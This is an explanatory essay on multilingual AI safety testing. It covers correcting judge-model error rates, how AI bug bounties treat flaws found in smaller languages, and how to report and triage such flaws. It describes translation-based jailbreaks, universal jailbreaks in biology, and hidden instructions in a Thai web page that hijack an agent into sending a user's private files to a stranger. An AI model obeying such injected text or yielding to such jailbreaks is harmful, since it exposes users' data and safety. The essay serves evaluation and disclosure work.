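A lab should publish both figures. The 14% describes how the model behaves now, and the 50% is a warning about a later version that understands more of the language. The 50% is not a forecast, because the other 72 prompts may differ in ways that also affect refusals.

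Aya 101's overall rate of harmful answers fell from 60% in English to 25% in Yoruba, but this apparent improvement could be due entirely to poorer comprehension. The model understood 68% of the English prompts and 28% of the Yoruba ones. If all its harmful answers were to prompts it understood, it answered 88% of those prompts harmfully in English and 89% in Yoruba.

A model can give a harmful answer to a prompt it has not understood. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so some of its harmful answers must have been to prompts it had not understood. To measure how often a model gives harmful answers to prompts it understands, a lab should therefore use the marks for individual answers instead of dividing the overall rate of harmful answers by the overall rate of understanding.

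The same problem affects newer models. Across the models that Akinode and colleagues tested, the average harmful-response rate was 15.8% in English and 17.2% in the African languages. The models refused 78.1% of the time in English but 62.7% in the African languages, and deflected 6.1% of the time in English but 20.1% in the African languages. A lab that published only the harmful-response rate would have reported almost no difference between the languages. GPT-4.1 assigned these labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

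A model that understands a language better can refuse more often and also give harmful answers more often. On locally written prompts in Amharic, Grok 4.3 deflected less often than Grok 3 (about 27% of the time, down from about 50%), but it refused more often (54%, up from 37%) and gave harmful answers more often (18%, up from 13%).

### Illustration 2: correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge catches half of all harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If it flags 12% of a model's answers, the true rate is nearly 21%. The formula is:

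true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ (0.50 − 0.02) = 20.8%

If 208 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the judge correctly flags 104 of them and wrongly flags about 16 of the 792 safe ones. It therefore flags about 120 answers, or 12% of the total.

The formula comes from disease testing, where it is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It assumes that the human grades are correct and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on these answers as on the ones people checked. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge must also be better than chance. If the judge flags safe answers as often as harmful ones, the formula divides by zero.

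A lab has to estimate the two error rates from answers that people have graded, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If people have graded 100 harmful and 100 safe answers and the judge has graded 1,000 more, the 95% interval in this illustration runs from about 12% to 28%. Unlimited machine grading would narrow it only to about 13–26%. To narrow it much further, the lab would have to pay people to grade more answers.

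A judge's error rates on one model's answers may not apply to another's. In the Japanese test, the judge caught 51% of Model 1's unacceptable answers but only 37% of Model 2's. It rejected 2.75% of all Model 2's answers. Correcting that figure with Model 1's detection rate gives an estimate of 5.4% unacceptable answers, but people found 7.5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where using the same error rates for two models made the better one look worse. That experiment used exam questions, but the same could happen when a lab compares a model's safety before and after a repair.

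The correction does not help with a result of zero either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that if a judge reports 0%, human grading is needed to put an upper limit on the true rate. If a grader finds no harmful answers in 300 responses, the harmful-response rate is below 1% only if the grader catches every harmful answer. If it catches half, the limit is 2%, and if nobody knows how many it catches, the result sets no limit.

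### A checklist for a published result

A result for a language deserves trust if the lab can show all of the following:

- The lab reports that language separately, with the number of prompts for each kind of harm. A single score for seven languages does not qualify.
- Native speakers graded a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include answers the judge passed, because people who read only the flagged ones cannot find what it missed.
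- The lab gives the judge's detection and false-alarm rates for that language and that model, with the number of answers behind each.
- The lab measured comprehension, and counts refusals, harmful answers and misunderstood prompts separately. It also states how often the model replied in another language.
- The lab shows how often human graders disagreed before anyone settled the differences, how many graders there were, and which country or community they had in mind when they decided what was harmful.

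## Which language flaws bug bounties pay for

AI bug bounty rules rarely mention languages. The reward depends mainly on the kind of harm a flaw causes. A tester could earn thousands of dollars for showing that a web page in Thai can hijack an AI agent (a model that acts for a user, for example by browsing or sending email). Reporting a model that gives self-harm advice only in Swahili might earn $500 to $1,000 from one programme, or a discretionary payment from another. Reporting an ethnic stereotype in Telugu would probably earn nothing.

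### OpenAI's three bounties

To earn a bounty, most language flaws in ChatGPT would have to qualify for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026. OpenAI accepts reports of harmful actions by agents, leaks of its proprietary information and ways around its account controls. It excludes jailbreaks, as well as breaches of its content policy with no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples are rude language and information anyone could easily find with a search engine.

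OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for another flaw if it gives a direct path to user harm and specific steps would fix it. A harmful answer in a smaller language would usually have to qualify under this clause. The second condition is probably harder to meet, because a Swahili speaker can show that an answer is dangerous but may not know whether OpenAI should retrain the model or adjust a classifier.

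The top reward in OpenAI's safety bug bounty is $7,500, for severe flaws that testers can reproduce consistently and that come with clear recommendations for a fix, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. A few days after the launch, the programme's page showed two rewards averaging $500, Quinn reported in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

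The private Bio Bounty pays far more for a much narrower kind of flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge. The previous round's rules, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required a tester to find one prompt that got answers to all five questions, starting from a new chat and without setting off moderation.

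OpenAI did not exclude any language, so a tester could have written the prompt in Zulu. But a weakness in one language would rarely be enough to win. If translating questions into some language got harmful answers to 45% of them, and the results for the five questions were independent, translation would work on all five only about 2% of the time (0.45⁵). It would have to work on about 87% of questions to have an even chance of winning. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial wins, at its discretion.

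OpenAI's security bounty covers flaws in its software. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the company raised the rewards in November. Critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones up to $100,000. A language flaw would presumably qualify only if it were also a software flaw, for instance if mixing Arabic and Latin text let one user read another's chats.

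Most people earn far less than the maximum reward. In the three months before Quinn's article, the security bounty's average payment was $590.95, although its maximum was already $100,000. The average has probably risen since November, because the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic pays for reports of flaws in its infrastructure and code through a public programme on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others. Anthropic's policy of May 7, 2026 excludes anything related to a model's content or responses, including jailbreaks. It gives a separate email address for such problems but offers no reward for reporting them.

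Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks through private bounties. In 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as biology and cyber security. An earlier invite-only bounty covered safety issues in the company's released models. Its description did not require the issues to be universal, so a serious flaw in Swahili might have fitted that bounty better than the 2024 one.

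In 2025, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 and narrowed the subject to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited applications from experienced red teamers and people who had shown they could find jailbreaks, and said that limiting the number of participants would let staff give timely feedback. A Yoruba speaker who had never tried to break a model would have had little to support an application. When that round ended in May 2025, Anthropic moved the participants to a new invite-only bounty. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats, which could include Vietnamese ones, that people found on public forums or social media.

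Anthropic has sometimes paid for jailbreaks that were not universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned a total of $55,000 in an earlier contest with eight levels. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a jailbreak that was borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, but they still had to pass all eight levels.

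Anthropic also opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyber-attacks. The announcement gives no reward amounts and does not mention human languages. At the same time, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating these jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among Anthropic's partners in this work.

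Four scores determine the rating. The last column of the table illustrates how they might apply to a jailbreak that consists only of translating a request into another language.

| Score | What it measures | A translated request |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Low if the model's answers in that language are unreliable |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it works for | Low if it works on only a few requests |
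| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it | High, since a translation tool is enough |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn of it | High, since researchers published the method in 2023 |

If the capability gain is zero, Anthropic rates the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, Anthropic adds the four scores and treats the resulting level as a minimum. It may raise the level for several reasons, for instance if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model and will take a long time to fix. A language gap that Anthropic could close only by retraining the model might qualify for a higher level.

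The scale does not cover most everyday harm. Anthropic's cyber classifiers are not meant to stop fraud and scams that involve no malware or other cyber element, so a jailbreak that only produced scam messages in Hausa would fall outside this programme, even if people lost their savings to the scam.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools and information attackers already have. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that return information easily found with a search engine, and in 2023 Google excluded harmful answers that were already available online. None of the three specifies which language the existing information must be in. Dangerous instructions may be easy to find online in English but unavailable in Hausa. An attacker with a translation tool would gain little from a Hausa version, but one who could not search in English might gain a lot. A lab could settle this by stating which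 of these attackers it uses as its baseline.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek reported that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, although Google encourages people to report them by other means. But the programme pays for "rogue actions" and theft of sensitive data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, and prompt injection can cause both.

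This is probably because Google pays for what an attack does to a victim, not for the injected text itself. In 2023, Google similarly accepted hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account but excluded jailbreaks that affected only the tester's own session. This distinction favours language flaws in agents over harmful answers in a chat.

The top reward for an AI flaw is $20,000, or $30,000 with multipliers. Google counts a flaw as an AI issue if interacting with a model is an integral part of it, and natural language is one example of such interaction. That definition applies equally to Thai and English. (Google's recent pause on product reports, which Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes to invalid AI-written submissions, affects a different programme.)

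Quinn notes that Microsoft has also expanded its bounties to include AI. Meta helps fund a contest in hijacking AI agents, run by the testing company Gray Swan. People who find harmful answers in either company's models can also report them to Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays for flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists Microsoft's Copilot and Meta's Llama 4 and Muse Spark.

### Mozilla's 0DIN

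Of these programmes, 0DIN looks the most promising for someone who finds a harmful answer in a smaller language, because it accepts jailbreaks of a model's guardrails even if they aren't universal. The reward is uncertain because 0DIN has published different amounts. Its terms of October 2, 2026 rate such jailbreaks from low to high severity, and a high rating can bring up to $5,000, but its reward table from June lists only $500 to $1,000.

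0DIN recommends sending a short summary first, and promises to reply within three business days with a decision on scope and a likely reward range. A tester can therefore learn whether a flaw is in scope before doing most of the work. This is especially useful for language flaws because the terms do not mention languages.

Some of the general conditions could exclude language flaws. The model must be in common use, which might rule out one built for a single region, such as SeaLLM, the Southeast Asian model that often wrote hateful posts in Singlish. The flaw must also affect the latest generation of the model. That is reasonable for a buyer of new flaws, but it excludes flaws found only in older models, which people may keep using in their language after a new release.

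Whether a jailbreak earns a reward also depends on its subject. 0DIN's June list excluded jailbreaks about illegal drugs for all Claude models, but not for OpenAI's or Google's models. A Thai-language request about illegal drugs that got past the safeguards could therefore have earned a reward on Gemini but not on Claude.

### Gray Swan's relaunched Arena

Gray Swan relaunched Arena, its public contest platform, in October with $300,000 in prizes. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the opening contest, on prompt injection (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Gray Swan released new scenarios each week until November 2. Kahn mentions no rules or prizes concerning languages.

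Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that setting up these attacks takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. He thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to test the most advanced models. This probably makes it harder to find testers for smaller languages, who need to know both the language and how agents work.

Still, the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, and the new platform has exercises for beginners. Gray Swan invites top performers to join real testing projects. A lab that wanted more Yoruba speakers in its contests could pay some of them to do the beginner exercises first.

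### Who may enter and what stays secret

The table gives the conditions for five programmes. None of the terms it draws on requires testers to look for flaws using a particular human language, or bars them from using one.

| Programme | Who may enter | What is secret |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply through the public programme | Not stated in the announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts, who need a ChatGPT account | All prompts, answers, findings and communications, under the previous round's non-disclosure agreement |
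| Anthropic's public programme | People not on a sanctions list or living in a country under US sanctions | The flaw, until Anthropic gives written confirmation |
| 0DIN | Adults, and some minors, outside countries under US sanctions | Details during the two-week check, and until publication if 0DIN buys the flaw |
| Gray Swan's Arena | Open to beginners; vetted testers only in private contests | Private contests require a non-disclosure agreement |

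The sanctions rules affect some languages much more than others. 0DIN names Iran, Syria and Sudan among the countries whose residents it cannot pay. Most people who know everyday speech in Khartoum live in Sudan, so the programme depends on Sudanese people abroad to find flaws in that dialect, and they may miss recent slang or insults. The labs may have no legal choice, but they could use their own rosters to test dialects when most speakers are excluded from bounties.

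0DIN lets people remain anonymous when it publishes the flaws they report, but it pays them only after they submit government photo identification. Testers outside the United States must also complete a US tax form. Someone who has found a model repeating dangerous claims about a local religious group may not want a record of having tested that subject.

0DIN excludes employees and contractors of the company whose product has the flaw, and anyone else who has a business relationship with that company. If OpenAI hires a Swahili speaker as a tester and then decides not to act on one of their findings, the tester cannot sell it to 0DIN.

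### Three hypothetical findings

Suppose three people find new flaws in widely used products. The first finds that a chatbot refuses to give advice on self-harm in English but gives it in Swahili. The second finds that a model asked in Telugu for a short story makes the thief a member of a particular ethnic group. The third finds that hidden instructions in a Thai web page make an agent send the user's private files to a stranger. The table shows how each flaw would probably fare if the programme covered the product.

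| Programme | Swahili self-harm advice | Telugu stereotype | Thai web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Possible, at OpenAI's discretion | Unlikely | Yes, if it works at least half the time |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's public programme | No | No | Unclear |
| Google's AI programme | No | No | Probably |
| 0DIN | Probably | Unlikely | Yes |

The Swahili flaw clearly harms users, so it meets the first condition of OpenAI's case-by-case clause. The finder could meet the second by suggesting that OpenAI add Swahili examples to the self-harm classifier, or show a crisis message when someone mentions self-harm in Swahili. "Make the model safer in Swahili" would probably be too vague. Evidence from many differently worded requests would also help, because OpenAI could dismiss one bad answer as an isolated error.

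0DIN is a better prospect for the Swahili flaw, but it may not count the flaw as a jailbreak. Its October terms describe a guardrail jailbreak as the use of malicious or altered prompts, and an ordinary question in Swahili may be neither. Its reward table is broader and covers any bypass of safety guardrails to produce restricted content. The finder should send a summary first and ask whether the flaw qualifies.

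The Telugu stereotype is harder to classify because the model produced it in response to an innocent request, without the user bypassing any safeguards. OpenAI might well treat it as a content policy breach with no demonstrable harm, much like its example of rude language. Anthropic would direct the finder to its email address, and Google to its channel for content problems.

The same bias could qualify if an agent acted on it. If an OpenAI agent sorting job applications in Telugu rejected people from one ethnic group, the finder could report a potentially harmful action. OpenAI accepts such reports if the harm is plausible and material. A tester who notices a stereotype in a story might therefore check whether it also affects decisions about people.

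The language of the Thai page hardly matters, because sending private files to a stranger is harmful regardless, and the staff who check the report can see that it happened without reading Thai. 0DIN treats this as unauthorised access to data through an application and rates it low to medium, which would earn up to $2,500. The rating could be higher if the agent changed the user's data or ran code.

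Anthropic's position on the Thai page is less clear, because its public policy does not mention prompt injection. If the page made Claude Code, its programming agent, run a command without the user's permission, Anthropic might treat this as a flaw in its code. But Anthropic warned in the May policy that it was already working on a broader fix for such flaws and would probably close new reports as duplicates.

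OpenAI's requirement that a hijack work at least half the time could exclude some serious language flaws. A page that works 30% of the time would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 300 of every 1,000 agents that visited it. Zhang and colleagues found that models behave less consistently in low-resource languages, so a hijack in Khmer or Lao might miss the threshold more often than one in English.

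Chance can also lead staff to reject a borderline flaw that qualifies. If the true success rate is 60% and staff try the page ten times, they will see fewer than five successes about one time in six. A finder can reduce this risk by making 100 attempts and reporting every result.

### A tester's choice

A freelance tester who speaks Swahili has to decide which of these flaws to look for. The expected pay per hour is

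hourly pay = chance of a reward × size of the reward ÷ hours of work

The odds and hours in the table are invented. The rewards are within the ranges that the programmes offer.

| Target | Chance of a reward | Reward | Hours | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak in biology | 2% | $50,000 | 100 | $10 |
| Hijack of an agent | 10% | $7,500 | 50 | $15 |
| Harmful answer in Swahili, clearly in scope | 50% | $500 | 10 | $25 |
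| The same answer, at the lab's discretion | 10% | $500 | 10 | $5 |
| Excluded flaw | 0% | $0 | 10 | $0 |

With these odds, the $500 reward is worth more per hour than the $50,000 one and is much less risky. A tester who spends 100 hours on the universal jailbreak has a 98% chance of earning nothing, compared with about 0.1% for a tester who makes ten separate attempts at the $500 reward. This assumes there are enough different flaws to find and that the programme pays for each one separately.

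A biologist with a long record of breaking models might have a 10% chance of finding the universal jailbreak, which would mean an expected $50 an hour. A Swahili-speaking teacher with no biology would have almost no chance, and might not get into the programme at all. Large prizes therefore attract experienced jailbreakers much more than people who know a particular language and place.

Even the best option for the Swahili speaker compares poorly with ordinary paid work. OpenTrain advertised $20 to $22 an hour for Bengali testers, whether or not they found a flaw. Many people would prefer that to an uncertain $25. A bounty may work better as extra income for someone who has already noticed a problem and needs only an hour or two to document it.

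A lab could attract more language testing by raising rewards or by making its scope clearer. In the table, the harmful Swahili answer is worth $5 an hour when payment is at the lab's discretion. Raising the reward from $500 to $2,200 would bring this to $22. Keeping the reward at $500 and announcing that such answers are in scope would bring it to $25, if the announcement raised the chance of payment from 10% to 50%. The lab would pay more often under the clearer rule, but much less each time.

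### Arguments for narrow rules

Labs have good reasons to offer their largest rewards for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that these are among the most significant weaknesses in high-risk fields. An attacker who finds one does not need to know a smaller language or search for the particular questions on which a model fails. Fixing a universal jailbreak could also protect people in every language, so it may help many more people than fixing one Swahili answer.

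Harmful answers also fit badly into a system designed for software flaws. In 2023, OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first bounty because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Google gave a related reason in 2025, saying that it wants its reward programme to bring in security flaws and abuse issues, and does not think rewards are the right way to handle content problems.

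The number of possible reports is a difficulty for bug bounties. Suppose a lab paid $500 for every harmful answer in any of 100 languages, and its model gave harmful answers to 10% of the 315 prompts in a public test set when they were translated into each language. Someone with a translation tool could submit 3,150 harmful answers and claim almost $1.6 million. Most of that money would pay for weaknesses the lab could have measured more cheaply itself.

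These labs also do not appear to be excluding other languages deliberately. Anthropic says it prefers security reports in English, but that preference does not limit which languages people may test. A Thai speaker can earn as much as an English speaker for hijacking an agent.

### Arguments for paying for everyday harm

Rules that treat all languages alike can still leave some speakers with less protection. If a chatbot gives self-harm advice only in Swahili, only Swahili speakers encounter the flaw, and most programmes would pay them nothing for reporting it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest jailbreak rewards are meant to stop deliberate attackers, which does little for a Swahili speaker who asks for help in good faith.

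Bug bounties are even less likely to pay for local harms than for transfer flaws. In the Hausa case that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, a model recommended toxic local products as safe. That answer could poison someone, but it would probably fail the usual tests for a jailbreak because the user did not attack the model and the answer would not help anyone build a weapon. 0DIN might reject it for the same reason as the Telugu stereotype.

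OpenAI's rules also weaken the argument that bounties cannot handle safety problems. Since March, OpenAI has been willing to pay for reports of some harms to users if the problem has a specific remedy, as a missing crisis message in Swahili does. Anthropic's earlier bounty for safety issues in released models is another precedent, although only people the company invited could take part.

The cost argument applies mainly to paying for each answer. Anthropic's public programme pays only once for several software flaws with the same cause, and a lab could do something similar for languages. It could pay $500 for the first good evidence of a weakness in each combination of language and harm, covering five kinds of harm. For 100 languages, it would owe at most $250,000, the same as for five universal jailbreaks at OpenAI's current rate.

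Such a rule would need a clear standard of evidence. For a flaw that appears only outside English, the lab could ask for harmful answers to ten different requests on the same subject, along with the model's refusals in English. For a local harm, a second person who knows the place would have to confirm the report. That would add to the cost, but the lab could limit the expense by starting with dangerous medical advice and self-harm in a few languages.

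On balance, the labs have a stronger case against an unlimited bounty for bad answers than against a small one with fixed limits. A small bounty would still miss many stereotypes and insults, whose harm is harder to agree on. Organised testing, such as Singapore's challenges, is probably a better way to find those, because testers can look for them without first proving that each one is dangerous.

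### Rewards by language

No lab appears to publish the number of bounty reports or rewards by language. SecurityWeek put Google's total rewards for flaws in AI products at more than $430,000 by October 2025, and HackerOne grouped the winners of Anthropic's contest by the kind of jailbreak they used. These figures don't show whether anyone earned a reward for a flaw in Hindi, for example.

Without such a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell whether bounties bring in few language flaws or, if so, why. Testers may not be looking for them, or staff may be rejecting the reports they receive. If a lab received 200 reports about Hindi and paid for two, it should review the bounty's scope and how staff judge Hindi reports. If it received none, it would do better to advertise the bounty to Hindi speakers or pay some of them to test than to change how it judges reports.

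A lab could publish these figures without revealing how any attack works. For each language, it would need to give only the number of reports, the number accepted and the total paid. It could combine languages with very few reports to protect the people who sent them. It should record the language of the flaw separately from the language of the report, because a Hindi flaw described in English would otherwise count as an English one.

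## Reporting a flaw found in another language

Suppose a nurse in Mombasa asks a chatbot, in Swahili, to write a patient a reminder to take a tablet at 8 p.m. The chatbot writes *saa nane usiku*. Word for word, this means "hour eight, night", but Swahili speakers count the hours of the night from about 6 p.m., so the patient would take the tablet at 2 a.m. This flaw is mild, but a lab could easily miss it. The nurse needs a channel that accepts such reports, and even if she has one, anyone at the lab who translates the reminder word for word will think it is correct.

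### Channels and their languages

Many AI companies have no channel for outsiders. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Policies that mentioned harmful answers or jailbreaks often excluded them. Of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted them. Eight companies, including OpenAI, sent people with AI problems to a separate channel, such as an online form, an in-app feature or an email address, and paid nothing for those reports. (OpenAI has since begun paying for some safety flaws.)

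Piao and colleagues sorted the policies' contents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and response times. Language was not one of them, and nobody appears to have counted how many companies accept reports in languages other than English. The table therefore relies on examples. The first two rows describe Anthropic, and the other three are partly inferred from how such channels work.

| Channel | Languages | Legal protection |
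|---|---|---|
| Bounty platform | Rules and form in English; language of replies not stated | A promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules |
| Email address | Instructions in English; language of replies not stated | Unclear for jailbreaks, which the bounty rules exclude |
| Button or form in the product | Labels probably match the app's language; language of replies not stated | Depends on the company's terms of use |
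| Contact with a researcher at the lab | Any language the two people share | Nothing beyond the lab's published policies |
| Public paper | Any, though staff are most likely to notice one in English | Nothing beyond the lab's published policies |

Even choosing an email address can be confusing. Anthropic gave users one address for safety problems in August 2025 and another in its bounty rules of May 2026. The nurse could reasonably use either, but she would not know whether the same staff read both.

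Mozilla prefers reports in English, but its *Web Bug Bounty FAQ* asks people who are not fluent to write in their native language and warns that the reply may take longer. By contrast, Ycode, a small web company, requires "clearly-written English" in its *Responsible Disclosure Program*.

Bounty platforms can also help with translation. HackerOne lists eight languages into which users can translate a report, and another version of the list, *Supported Languages*, has 17, including Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. Neither includes Swahili, Bengali or Yoruba. Both lists cover only the languages HackerOne translates into, so staff may be able to translate a Swahili report into English, but the nurse could not use the feature to read their reply in Swahili.

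### Legal protection for the finder

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included a safe harbour, but only 18% of the others did.

The nurse hardly needs this protection, because she made an ordinary request. Someone who spends a week trying to jailbreak a model in Swahili needs it much more and may not have it. Anthropic offers a safe harbour for research that follows its bounty rules, but does not make clear whether this covers the testing behind a jailbreak reported by email. Anthropic accepts questions about whether planned research fits its rules, so a tester should ask first.

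Testers can also lose their accounts. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests in Swahili may look much like an attacker to a lab's monitoring system.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. That policy applies only to American prosecutors, and most speakers of Swahili, Hausa and Telugu live outside the United States. A tester in Nairobi, for example, would still have to consider Kenyan law.

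### A report that staff can check

A good report lets someone who does not know the language repeat the test and understand the harm. GitHub, which hosts software projects, asks for a short summary, steps to reproduce the flaw with evidence, and a statement of its impact. A language flaw needs more detail. The nurse's report might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Product, version and date | ExampleChat 4.1, Android app, November 12, 2026 |
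| Language, place and script | Standard Swahili, Kenya, Latin letters |
| Original request | *Niandikie kikumbusho: kidonge kimoja, 8 p.m.* ("Write me a reminder: one tablet, 8 p.m.") |
| Original answer | *Meza kidonge kimoja saa nane usiku.* |
| Literal gloss of the answer | swallow – tablet – one – hour – eight – night |
| Natural translation | Take one tablet at 2 a.m. |
| Why it is harmful locally | Swahili speakers count night hours from about 6 p.m., so a patient would take the tablet six hours late. The correct wording is *saa mbili usiku* ("hour two, night"). |
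| Trials | Wrong time in 12 of 20 new chats |
| English control | Wrong time in none of 20 new chats |

The literal gloss shows staff which word is wrong, and the natural translation shows them what a local reader would understand. Staff would probably see nothing wrong if the nurse gave only the gloss, and they might suspect that she had mistranslated the answer if she gave only the translation.

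The reporter should copy the original wording as text and attach a screenshot as evidence. If staff have to retype a request, they can change the spelling or script, and the model may respond differently. The report should also name the country where the wording is used, because a word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another. Confirmation from a second speaker would help too, especially for insults and stereotypes, because speakers may disagree about them.

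The English control shows whether the chatbot gets the time wrong only in Swahili or also in English. A further control would be to ask in English for a reminder written in Swahili. If the error persisted, the cause would probably be how the model writes times in Swahili rather than how it reads Swahili requests.

Twenty trials are enough to show a large difference. With 12 errors, the true rate in Swahili is probably between 36% and 81%. The English rate could be as high as 14%, but chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large. The nurse should start a new chat for each trial, because a mistake in one answer can influence the next.

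### How triage can lose a true report

No lab appears to publish figures on how often it wrongly closes reports of flaws found in other languages, so the risks below are mostly inferences from the rules and from how translation works.

The simplest problem is that nobody on the triage team reads the language. Staff could repeat the nurse's request and get *saa nane usiku* again without knowing whether it was wrong. Anthropic does not pay rewards for software reports that lack enough detail to reproduce the flaw. A report of a flaw in another language can meet that standard even if staff cannot judge the harm.

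Machine translation may then hide the harm. If a tool translates the answer as "Take one tablet at eight at night", the answer appears to match the request, and staff could close the report as mistaken. A safety-trained model may also refuse to translate the worst passages, as happened to the researchers who prepared the dialect prompts for *Not Safe for All*.

Some flaws appear only occasionally. Piao and colleagues found that five companies gave a lack of reproducibility as a reason to exclude AI flaws. If a model makes an error in 20% of chats, staff who try three times have a 51% chance of missing it. They would need 14 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The report should therefore include the number of trials, and staff should make at least as many attempts as the finder did.

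The lab may also have changed the model since the finder tested it. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty* advises companies to pause non-critical updates during a bounty. That is impractical for a permanent reporting channel, so staff should test the version named in the report if they still have it. An error that has disappeared from the current version may return in a later one.

Staff may also close a Swahili report as a duplicate of an English one. This is reasonable if the same fix will work in both languages, but staff often cannot know that in advance.

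A second speaker of the language could catch many of these mistakes before the lab closes a report. Half an hour of a speaker's time would cost $11 at $22 an hour, the top rate in OpenTrain's advert for Bengali testers. The lab could use speakers already on its roster, although nobody will be available for some languages.

### When a translated flaw is new

Companies have good reason to combine reports, because anyone with a translation tool can turn one known jailbreak into dozens. When several people report the same software flaw, Anthropic pays only the first.

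The first-report rule can disadvantage people who write slowly in English. A Swahili speaker who needs a week to write a clear report may lose the reward to someone who found the flaw later but reported it first.

For AI safety problems, HackerOne instead recommends paying a fixed amount for each "flag", such as getting a model to produce an image with blood, because people can trigger the same problem in several ways. A company that uses flags still has to decide whether using another language counts as another way to trigger the same problem.

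For a software flaw, staff can often find the faulty code and see whether two reports have the same cause. A model's harmful answer may have no such identifiable fault. A more practical test is whether repairing the English flaw also fixes the Swahili one. Until staff know, they can link the two reports and keep both open. Here is how that test would apply to some invented reports:

| Report | Decision |
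|---|---|
| A known English jailbreak also works in Swahili, and the lab has not repaired it yet | Link the reports and decide after the repair |
| The jailbreak still works in Swahili after the lab has stopped it in English | New flaw |
| The model refuses a request in English but answers it in Swahili | New flaw, unless someone has already reported it in Swahili |
| Another nurse reports the same clock error with different wording | Duplicate |
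| The model makes the clock error in Amharic, whose speakers also count hours from about dawn and dusk | Link the reports, because one repair might fix both |

A lab can decide separately whether a report is new and whether it earns a reward. The second nurse's report might earn nothing, but the lab could still use her wording as another example when it checks the repair. The main drawback of keeping linked reports open is that finders wait longer for a decision. A lab could make the wait easier by telling them which report theirs depends on and when it expects to repeat the test.

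### Proposals for shared reporting

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a reporting system for AI flaws modelled partly on software security. Its 34 authors include experts in machine learning, law and social science, according to the Knight Institute. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who find a flaw currently either email the developer and hear nothing more or publicise it on social media, and neither ensures a repair.

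The paper makes three main proposals. The first is a standard report form, with rules for testing in good faith, to make flaws easier to reproduce and sort. The second is protection from lawsuits and punitive account bans. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse that would record known flaws and what developers have done about them.

The argument for a centre is that flaws can transfer between systems with similar training data or designs. This may be especially true in smaller languages, where labs have less text to choose from and may train on much of the same material. If so, one Swahili speaker's report could help several labs.

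At present, the finder has to do most of that work. Anthropic (2026), in a policy it has since closed, asked people who found a flaw in several companies' services to report it to each company separately. For the nurse, that could mean five forms and five sets of questions in English. Many apps also run on another company's model, and Piao and colleagues note that finders may not know which company to contact. They recommend that app makers either forward reports or name the model's developer.

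A centre could accept one report in Swahili, pay for one translation and send it to every lab concerned. This goes further than the proposal, since Stanford HAI's description of it does not mention languages. A standard form would also need fields for dialect, script and a word-for-word translation to be much use for flaws like the nurse's.

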